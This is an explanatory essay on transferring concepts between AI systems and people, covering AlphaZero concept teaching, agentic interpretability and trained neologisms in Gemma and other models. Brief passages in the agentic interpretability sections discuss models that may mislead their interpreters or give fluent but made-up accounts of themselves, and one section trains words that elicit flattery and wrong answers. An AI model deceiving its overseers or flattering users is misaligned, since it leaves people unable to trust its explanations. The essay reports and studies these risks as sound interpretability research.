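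AlphaZero is a program that learned chess without any human knowledge of the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in the program that were unfamiliar to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), had looked for human chess concepts and found that many correspond closely to something in the program's activations.

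There is also some reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

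### Finding a concept without a name

Building a concept vector usually requires someone to collect examples of the concept. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations of the game, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search selects one line of play and rejects many others. If there is a reason for that choice, some concept should be more present in the selected line than in the rejected ones.

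For each concept, a program looks for the vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T.

Here z⁺_t is the list of activations at one layer after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻_t is the same for a rejected line, T is the length of the lines, and d is the number of activations in the layer. Making the sum small leaves most entries of v at zero. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they use these zeros to keep irrelevant information out of the unit.

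A vector of all zeros solves the problem as stated, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two lines. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has three activations. The preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 3) after two. The smallest vector that gives a gap of at least 1 both times is (0.5, 0, 0). It uses only the first activation, which is higher in the preferred line at both steps. A real layer can have 16,384 activations, so comparing only two lines would leave many possible vectors. The program therefore compares the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves, which also makes it less likely that v mixes two concepts.

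AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and then the method reverses the inequality. If the search rates two lines about equally, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the method ignores the pair.

Schut and colleagues also narrowed their search to positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero learned whatever separates the two versions late in training, so it is probably advanced.

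To choose layers, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. For each set, they counted the independent directions in the activations as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. Layer 19 had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, and layer 23 had 6,771 and 6,544. These modest differences suggested that both layers might contain something human play lacks.

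### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they stand for concepts people already know or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by first trying to teach each concept to another network.

1. They collected *prototypes*, positions that exemplify the concept. The program searches each candidate position and keeps it if the preferred line scores at least as high on v as a rejected line at every step.
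2. As the student, they took the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. Such a student understands chess but apparently not the concept.
3. They trained the student to match the final version's choices on some of the prototypes, picked at random.
4. They tested it on the rest.

The requirement in step 2 alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the rest, the researchers compared students trained on prototypes with students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 self-play training steps. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions than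 the students trained on random positions did. Prototypes are evidently good chess lessons in general, which matters for interpreting the grandmasters' results.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, then from the same number of directions for AlphaZero's games. A concept's novelty score is

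error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. The two filters together would leave about 17 out of 1,000 candidates.

This measures novelty against the games grandmasters have played, as AlphaZero represents them. An idea could therefore count as new even if grandmasters know it but seldom get to use it, or reject it as too risky. Schut and colleagues chose the measure because they expected any description in words to make a new concept sound like existing ones.

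### Four grandmasters

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for the range of things a learner can do with help but not alone. A concept just beyond the best human play is more likely to fall in that zone for a champion than for anyone else. All four participants had held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players.

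In the first phase of the experiment, each player tried to find the best continuation in four positions for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the player studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, the player tried four new positions per concept (one player had one fewer). Positions were assigned at random to the first or third phase. The players explained their thinking throughout, but nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together.

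Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total evidently counts the repeated positions twice, so each player attempted 24 to 31 different positions. The table shows how often the players found AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
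| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be correct if the player scored 7 out of 16. According to the study's 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues counted a right move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This makes lucky guesses less of a concern, although someone had to judge the reasoning.

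In one position, a player developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This left the black pawn on h6 and weakened Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, although the usual count makes this a bad trade of 9 points for 6. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. In another position with the same concept, AlphaZero's plan involved advancing a pawn that stood in front of its own king. The player found neither idea at first. On this concept, the player scored zero out of four before the teaching and two out of four afterwards.

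The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one found a plan useful but "not natural". They also found the positions hard, and one called them "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do."

### How strong the evidence is

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 even if the teaching did nothing and each player was equally likely to get better or worse. The player who improved most had solved nothing in the first phase, so had the most room to improve and may simply have had a bad start.

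The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small to fit these counts. With 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with about seven using the reported figure. This would still be statistically significant, but the 13 results come from only four people and are not fully independent.

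The bigger problem is that there was no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from practice, or from easier positions happening to land in the last phase. Schut and colleagues also mention *priming*, meaning that the players may have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but a player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions also knows what kind of move is likely to be correct on this test.

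Some of the student networks learned from random AlphaZero positions instead of prototypes, which provided a comparison that the grandmasters lacked. A similar control would have been possible with people if each player had studied the prototypes for two concepts and taken a test on four. If they improved equally on the concepts they hadn't studied, they had learned something general about AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues gave every player different concepts to try as many as possible, so no concept was tested on two people. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right, because the study makes it likely that the players learned something useful from AlphaZero but doesn't identify what they learned.

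### The machine's concept or a neighbour of it

A learner can find AlphaZero's move without learning the concept behind it. Suppose the concept is "provoke a weakness now that makes a sacrifice work later". A player who had learned only "consider a quiet move before the obvious one" might solve many of the same puzzles.

The teaching materials would not have corrected this. The players studied only examples of each concept, with no counterexamples to show where it stops applying. The final test also used only examples, so it could not reveal that a player's version of a concept was too broad. Positions that look similar, but in which the natural move is best, would have exposed the mistake. A useful pair might differ only in whether a pawn is on h6.

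It would also help to have a player sort 50 new positions into those that use the concept and those that don't. The program can use the concept vector to label the same positions, by calculating whether each one satisfies the inequalities, and the researchers could measure agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa. High agreement on positions near the boundary would be good evidence that the player and AlphaZero share the concept.

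Schut and colleagues had trouble putting the concepts into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and acknowledge that what its examples have in common may not be obvious. To learn more, they drew a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones people had already labelled. The concept in the bishop example was positively linked to White's control of space. Such links show how a new concept relates to known ones, but not what distinguishes it from them.

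A chess player may only need a concept close to AlphaZero's. She wants to win games, and a rough version that fits her own style could help her more than an exact one she can't apply at the board. But someone who wants to predict what AlphaZero will do needs to know exactly which cases its concept covers.

### A model that teaches through conversation

A language model can try to answer a learner's questions and notice what she has misunderstood, which AlphaZero couldn't do. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this ability to help people understand models. In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative in a conversation over many turns, keeps track of what the learner knows and finds confusing, and uses this to help her understand the model better. They contrast this with *inspective*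 interpretability, which examines the model's internals.

The AI's picture of the learner can be as simple as a note that she said she knew nothing about string theory, or as detailed as a map of everything she has and hasn't understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, the AI can only guess what she needs or explain everything at length. This may work for a simple idea but wastes effort on a difficult one.

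Conversation also lets the model aim for the learner's zone of proximal development. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero talks to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model introduces a new concept under a made-up name, designs puzzles around her weak point and answers her questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, received fixed examples regardless of what they had misunderstood. The new name could be a neologism that the model has learned to use, such as a word for its own notion of a "good" answer.

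Kim and colleagues also suggest how to test a learner. Suppose a function f gives the concept's true value, c = f(x, y), for an input x and, where relevant, the model's output y. After the conversation, the learner sees new cases and guesses the value, ĉ, and her score is how often ĉ matches c. For example, a learner might discover that a model rates flowery answers highly, then predict its ratings of answers she hasn't seen. If nobody can calculate f, the test can instead measure whether she improves at the task itself, for example whether her chess rating rises.

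### When the model cannot or will not explain itself

The method relies on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a period in which people could catch up with what models know. They accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think inspecting its internals may be more suitable.

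They do suggest one way to combine the two, called "open-model surgery". Researchers would change a model's internal activity while asking it to explain the effects, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see. This is only a proposed experiment, and an honest model could also fail it because it doesn't know what is happening inside it.

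That limitation applies to honest models too. As Kim and colleagues point out, native speakers form correct sentences without being able to teach the grammar behind them, and models often can't explain why they succeed at one task and fail at another. The learner may therefore have to propose test cases so that she and the model can work out its concept together. This is again the method of examples and counterexamples, except that the model's behaviour, rather than her judgment, determines the right answers.

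Neel Nanda, one of the five authors, has said separately that he sees the proposal as Kim's idea and mostly helped with its wording and framing. His own work still aims at interpreting models that may be deceptive, and he doubts that agentic interpretability has an advantage there. He likes the principle of trying simple methods first, and in his team's internal experiments, careful prompting often explained a behaviour without sparse autoencoders. His main worry is that a model that understands human psychology better could also be better at deceiving people. He would hesitate to make such methods standard practice before there are better solutions to deception, but he expects companies to build something similar anyway and wants research on the risk.

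### Results that depend on the conversation

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that what a person learns this way depends on the path the conversation takes. The person's questions become part of the method, so another researcher can't easily repeat the result, compare two methods fairly or isolate what made the difference. They add that a model's fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind its answer, and that the model may make things up, especially when describing its own limitations.

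Kim and colleagues had already conceded the first point. They call the arrangement "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and expect both people and models to vary a great deal from one conversation to the next. They suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development, measuring success on a final task, and having the model write a summary that other people can check. Stand-ins are cheap but may be too easy to teach, because a language model trained on much the same text as its teacher may already have the concept that a person would find strange.

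The objection is more serious for explanation than for teaching. Two students can have entirely different conversations with a tutor and still take the same exam. If researchers fix the held-out cases in advance, they can compare learners without making their conversations alike. The exam would also reveal a fluent but false explanation whenever it led the learner to wrong predictions, but not one that happened to give the right ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

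No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested agentic interpretability with real learners yet. A reasonable experiment would randomly assign people to study fixed examples, talk to a model that doesn't track what they understand, or talk to one that does, then test everyone on the same new cases. Suppose learners got 47% correct with fixed examples, as in the AlphaZero study, and 60% with adaptive teaching. Researchers would need roughly 230 independent answers in each group, or about 20 people answering 12 puzzles each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. There are too few world champions for such a study, but club players could learn ideas that grandmasters know and they don't. This would test the teaching without requiring a concept that is new to everyone.

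## Adding a word for the concept to the shared vocabulary

Even a well-tested definition is awkward to use. The shopper has to paste hers into every new conversation, and if she just asks for a "healthy" dinner, the model may revert to another meaning of the word. She could instead give her concept a new name, or *neologism*, such as "dayworthy", and ask for a dayworthy dinner. A chess player who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas may need a neologism even more, since no ordinary word comes close to describing the idea.

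### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues think people need new words both to teach models human concepts and to learn machine concepts. They argue in part that words survive when they are specific enough to be informative and general enough to use again, as "doomscroll" is. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys almost nothing. They want explanations of AI models to have a similar level of detail to the words that survive. A full record of a model's calculations is too detailed for anyone to follow, and a list of its inputs and outputs is too sparse for anyone to predict what the model will do next.

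A word also saves effort every time someone reuses it. English speakers can explain the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a feeling of warmth and cosiness in company, but they need a phrase each time. Words can also be combined with other words. Anyone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse". The shopper could likewise ask for a dayworthy lunch for six, or for a dessert that is nearly dayworthy.

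A new word also carries fewer assumptions. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in a network that tracked sentiment fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the network's concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to distinguish it from the human concept. People misread each other's terms too. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) warns that the public can easily take AI researchers' technical terms in their everyday sense. However, it recommends plainer descriptions rather than new words, such as replacing "affective AI" with "sentiment-conditioned response templates".

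Redefining a familiar word may not work well with models either. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of new Korean words, tested whether models could identify how speakers had formed each word. When the prompt included a definition, models did better on words coined after their training data ended than on older words, apparently because they kept their existing analysis of familiar words. This is only indirect evidence, since the task tested how a word is built rather than which cases it covers, but it gives the shopper a reason to prefer "dayworthy" to "healthy, in my sense".

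A model might take "dayworthy" to mean "fit for daytime" and leave out dinner, so she should ask the model to define the word before she supplies her own definition. She should also consider whether she needs a new word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. If "no added sugar" already covers what she means, she can use that phrase instead.

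### Three ways to add a word

She can write an entry for the word, put examples of its use in the prompt, or train the model to recognise it as a new token. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an *embedding*, a long list of numbers.

| | Written entry with decided cases | Examples in the prompt | Trained embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
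| What the model receives | A definition, and cases with verdicts | Cases only, each using the new word | A new token with its own embedding |
| What it takes | The definition she already has | About ten good examples | An open-weight model and hundreds of examples or more |
| Who can use it | People and any capable model | People and any capable model | Only the model it belongs to |
| Best for | A concept she can describe | A concept she recognises but can't describe | A concept that descriptions and a few examples fail to convey |
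| Main risk | The wording may not fit the cases | Several concepts may fit the same examples | Nobody can read the meaning off the numbers |

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared examples in the prompt with trained embeddings. In the prompt, they gave the model a made-up word and ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and told it to infer the word's meaning. They tested five concepts, including flattery and single-sentence answers. On average, the prompt moved Gemma-3-4B, a small model, 46% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training data, while trained embeddings moved it 101% of the way. The same prompt moved two much stronger models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, 96% and 86% of the way.

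A written entry with a few well-chosen cases is therefore the natural starting point for someone using a capable chatbot. Training an embedding makes more sense for someone who runs her own small model or is studying a concept she can't put into words.

### Training a new token

Training gives the token a meaning without a stated definition. The method relies on the old idea in linguistics that a word's meaning depends on the contexts in which it appears.

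1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and start it with the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Freeze everything else in the model, so that training can change only the new embedding. A prompt without the new word will then produce the same behaviour as before.
3. Collect questions and add a request that contains the word, such as "Give me a dayworthy answer."
4. Pair each question with a *chosen* response that shows the concept and a *rejected* response that does not, usually the model's ordinary answer.
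5. Adjust the embedding in small steps to make the chosen responses more likely compared with the rejected ones.

The last step needs a *loss*, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Let x be the question with its request, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to a response, and p₀ the probability it gave before training. The change in each response is

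C = log p(y_c | x) − log p₀(y_c | x) and R = log p(y_r | x) − log p₀(y_r | x),

and the loss is

−log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, typically 0.2. The first term shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the second shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start. These invented figures show why the loss needs both terms.

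| Situation | C | R | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chosen response gains, rejected one loses | 10 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Both lose, but the rejected one loses more | −10 | −35 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

By the first term alone, the last situation would be the best of the three, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer it should be learning. In their early experiments, Hewitt and colleagues saw both kinds of response become less likely and the model's text fall apart. Adding the second term made training much more stable. (They print one sign in the formula as a plus, but their explanation of it requires a minus, as in the version above. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, also use the minus.)

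### First trials: length, variety and "good"

Hewitt and colleagues first tried the method on Gemma 2B, an even smaller model. They conveyed human concepts to the model with two of their words, and conveyed one of the model's own concepts to people with a third.

The word for length replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". With "ensure", Gemma's answers to the test questions were always too short. With the new word, they met the limits much more often. In the published example, a recipe for tiramisu, Gemma's ordinary answer was 344 words too short, while the new word produced one of the right length. But the longer recipe lists ladyfingers, the sponge biscuits that tiramisu is made of, and then never uses them. The word had taught Gemma about length, which was the only thing the test measured.

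Without the new word for variety, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a number picked at random. Guessing evenly would give a 69% chance after ten guesses. The training data for the word came from a stronger model, which looked at its earlier answers to a question and wrote a different one. With the word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

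To learn Gemma's own standard for a good answer, they had it write seven answers to each of 50 questions and rate them from 1 to 5. They used the highest-rated answer as the chosen response and the lowest-rated as the rejected response. When the new word was used to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma wrote effusive ones, which it rated 3.8 on average. When asked for "extremely not" good answers, it wrote refusals and similar responses, which it rated 3.2. So a person can use the word to find out that Gemma rates rich language higher than its own refusals. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. The experiment also compares the new word only with its negation, so the ordinary word "good" might have had much the same effect.

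### Seven words for Gemma

The later study was larger. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B. They took 700 questions and had a strong model answer each one three times in the required style, which gave 2,100 training examples per concept. They then tested each word on 100 new questions and measured how much of the gap it closed:

(score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training data − usual score).

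For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, shrinking Gemma's answers to about two sentences. A result above 100% means that Gemma's answers showed the concept more strongly than the training answers did.

The table also shows how well Gemma could describe each word.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's long description | Gemma's best synonym |
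|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The results depended on the choice of loss. Training that only made the chosen responses more likely closed 70% of the gap on average, but just 30% for "like".

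These scores measure how strongly a word affects Gemma's style, not whether Gemma draws a boundary where a person would. The shopper would still have to test a trained "dayworthy" on held-out foods before relying on it.

### Asking a model what its new word means

The descriptions in the table are *self-verbalizations*, the model's own accounts of what a new word means to it. Gemma had never seen a definition of any of these words. One of them makes it answer wrongly, and Gemma described such answers as "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

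A fluent description may be made up, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues check it with *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word in the prompt with its description and measure whether the model behaves the same way. To get the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction, so both models contributed to the 83% result.

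The description of the "like" word was the clear failure. "Like" made up 9% of the words in the training answers for this word. The condensed description called for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" with fillers such as "like" and "you know?". It closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have detected how often Gemma used "like" and worked backwards from that. If so, even the 32% overstates how well Gemma could describe the word.

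Gemma's synonyms for this word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Its embedding had started as the embedding for "single". The word for wrong answers also started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Some of these synonyms evidently came from the starting word rather than from training. Training a word for the same concept from several starting words would show how much the starting word affects the synonyms.

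A high plug-in score can also be misleading. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, better than the word it described. The description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. But the training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect. "Rome is the capital of Spain" is a wrong answer by that standard, yet the description excludes it because it is a complete sentence. Gibberish scores well because it isn't correct either. Plug-in evaluation can therefore confirm that a description has the right effect on one measurement, but borderline cases are needed to show whether it covers the same answers as the word.

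A single attempt at a description is also unreliable. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained a block of 128 new embeddings that made the same model more likely to produce those numbers. When asked to describe the block, the model often gave a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant". So they built the description one sentence at a time, put each draft in the prompt and kept the drafts that made the model most likely to produce the numbers. Of 20 descriptions found this way, 18 named the right animal.

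The shopper could use this method without training anything. She could ask a model for 20 descriptions of the foods she calls dayworthy, have it sort foods she has already judged by each description, and keep the description that best matches her judgments. She would then need to test that description on held-out foods.

### "Lack"

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an odd result. Hewitt and his collaborators had trained a word for single-sentence answers and prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's response wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, they took this for a failure because they had hoped for a word like "short" or "concise".

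When asked for a tiramisu recipe and told "Give me a lack answer", Gemma replied, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training data's answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash had not been trained on the word, but asking it for a "lack" answer cut its median answer length from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonym* for a word that affects models the way the neologism does but that people see as unrelated to it. One example is "lack", which shortens answers although people wouldn't associate it with brevity. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma more flattering.

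"Machine-only" may be too strong, because the researchers do not report asking any people for a "lack" answer, and a person might well leave things out too. Not every odd word works, however. Asking for a "record" answer did not change the length. For the shopper, this means a word can have the right effect on the model and still be a poor choice for the shared vocabulary, because her family would not know what to buy if she wrote "lack" on the shopping list.

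### Using several words together

One argument for neologisms was that they can be combined, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this with three competing concepts. One word meant short answers, and another meant answers with more numbers. The third, "likely", meant answers that would be more probable than a reference answer under Gemini, a stronger model. They compared the trained words with a prompt containing five examples. The table shows success rates, with the harmonic mean for requests that combined concepts.

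| Request | Examples in the prompt | Trained words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Examples worked as well as the trained word, or better, whenever the request left out "likely". People have no ready word for what makes Gemini give text a high probability, and Gemma couldn't infer it from five examples. This is the best evidence so far that a trained word can convey a concept that is hard to convey otherwise. But Gemma is weak at learning from examples in a prompt, so a stronger model might have narrowed the difference.

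Other results on combining words are mixed. In the main study, the words appeared in only one sentence during training, "Give me a … answer". When a request used two of the words, they closed 52% of the gap on average. Training on a variety of sentences raised this to 76%. Park and colleagues trained two words on Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one for answers a child could follow. When the two were used together, answers were still short, but the word for child-friendly answers closed only 23% of its gap, compared with 69% on its own.

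Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained an "and" token to combine other tokens. They first trained separate tokens for requirements such as "answer in French" or "use three sentences". Then they froze those tokens and trained the "and" token on pairs of them. It also worked for pairs that were not in the training data and for groups of three. But a program can check whether a response meets these requirements, and nobody has shown that the method works for concepts with a blurred boundary.

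### Testing the two main objections

Hewitt and colleagues defend neologisms against the objection that ordinary words can already describe any concept. They argue that a long description is a poor substitute for a word, since without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This argument is about convenience, but several studies also allow a direct comparison of how well a trained word and a description work.

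| Task and model | Ordinary words | Trained word |
|---|---|---|
| Five AxBench concepts, Gemma-3-4B (0 to 2, higher is better) | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| Short answers, Mistral 7B (gap closed) | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Answers for children, Mistral 7B (gap closed) | 85.7% | 69.2% |
| Not making up answers, Llama 3.1 8B (share made up, lower is better) | 19.1% | 21.9% |

The first row comes from Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, who used different questions for the two scores. The next two rows come from Park and colleagues. In both studies, the ordinary words were the instructions used to produce the training data. The concepts could therefore be expressed in English from the start, which favours the objection.

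The last row comes from *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026), which trained an embedding on 20 written paragraphs about hallucination (when a model makes things up) instead of on examples. Telling the model not to produce the new token reduced made-up answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, but using the plain word "hallucinations" reduced them slightly more. Both worked mostly by making the model decline more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly.

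The objection holds up well for concepts that people can already describe. A trained word does about as well as a sentence, and the sentence takes less work to produce and is easier to check. However, Radevski and colleagues found that tokens and written instructions together worked better than either alone, so a trained word may be useful as a supplement. The case for neologisms is stronger for concepts like "likely", which have no good description yet.

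The other objection is that the gap will close by itself as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply, as the first section described, that models still respond strangely to some inputs and that superhuman models must contain knowledge people don't have. The newer results support both sides. Ten examples taught the Gemini models much more than they taught Gemma, so teaching a human concept to a model does seem to get easier as models grow. But for wrong answers, the same prompt closed 49% of the gap on Gemma and only about 40% on either Gemini model, perhaps because stronger models are less inclined to give wrong answers. Gemini also shared Gemma's odd response to "lack", so models can evidently become more alike without becoming more like people.

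### What a trained word can't do yet

Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues blocked it from producing them. It could follow a request that used the new word for flattery, but it couldn't use that word to warn someone that an answer was flattery. A shared vocabulary would require the model to both read and write the words. Park and colleagues did not block their new words, but when they asked Mistral about the one for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented others, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suggest that these were failed attempts at the new word, because the model had never seen it in an answer.

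An embedding's numbers also have meaning only in combination with the rest of its model, so a new model, or even a retrained version of the old one, may need a new embedding. A written definition and the examples used for training can both be reused with another model after a new round of testing, so the examples are worth keeping.

The trained word and the written definition may also produce different answers. In one comparison, Sastre and Rosá gave Llama the same definitions either as a trained embedding or as text in the prompt. The overall rates of right, made-up and declined answers were nearly identical, but agreement between the two forms on individual questions was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.35). Someone who has both forms of a word should test each separately.

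All of these words were trained in models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. The blog post on "lack" also says that nobody has characterised when self-verbalization works, and suggests it may be less likely to work for concepts that depend less on particular words.

### What an entry should record

Whichever form the word takes, a written entry makes it possible to check later what it meant. The shopper's entry might look like this.

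| Field | Entry for "dayworthy" |
|---|---|
| Use | An adjective for foods and meals; not the same as the FDA's "healthy" |
| Owner and purpose | The shopper, for groceries and dinners at home |
| Definition, version 4 | Mostly whole ingredients, with at most 2.5 grams of added sugar per serving |
| Limits she chose | The 2.5 grams, so a yogurt with 2.6 is not a counterexample |
| Accepted | Plain porridge, grilled salmon, lentil soup |
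| Rejected | Sweetened low-fat cereal, salad covered in creamy dressing |
| Closest pair | Porridge without syrup (accepted) and with it (rejected) |
| Undecided | Fruit smoothies; ask her |
| Depends on | "Added sugar", as on American food labels |
| Tests | Model, version and prompt; no disagreements on 60 random groceries; restaurants not tested |
| Changes | Version 3 accepted creamy salads; she changed her mind |

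Each verdict should have a short reason beside it, such as "too much dressing" for the creamy salad.

An entry for a machine concept, such as Gemma's "good", needs different evidence. The entry should name the exact version of the model and include the responses it chose and rejected. It should also include the model's description of the concept, marked as a hypothesis, and the description's plug-in score. The most useful figure would be how often a person who has studied the entry can predict the model's verdict on a new case.

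### When to reopen an entry

Changing the model or prompt requires a new test, but not immediately a new definition. If the updated model starts rejecting porridge, the shopper should first fix the prompt or go back to the old model.

The definition itself needs another look in these situations:

- several new counterexamples have the same cause, or a single one could do real harm, as with an allergy;
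- she wants to use the word for something new, such as restaurant meals;
- she has changed her mind about a case that the entry lists as decided;
- an undecided case has started to come up every week;
- a word that the definition depends on has changed, as "added sugar" would if the labelling rules did.

If she revises the definition, she has to correct the verdicts and run a new test, as before. If she has trained an embedding, she also has to remove the examples that reflect the old verdicts and retrain it, because editing the definition doesn't change the embedding.

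She should keep the old version with its date, since old shopping lists will still use the word in that sense. If she has split the concept in two, each half should get its own word. If a year passes and nobody asks for anything dayworthy, she can delete the entry.
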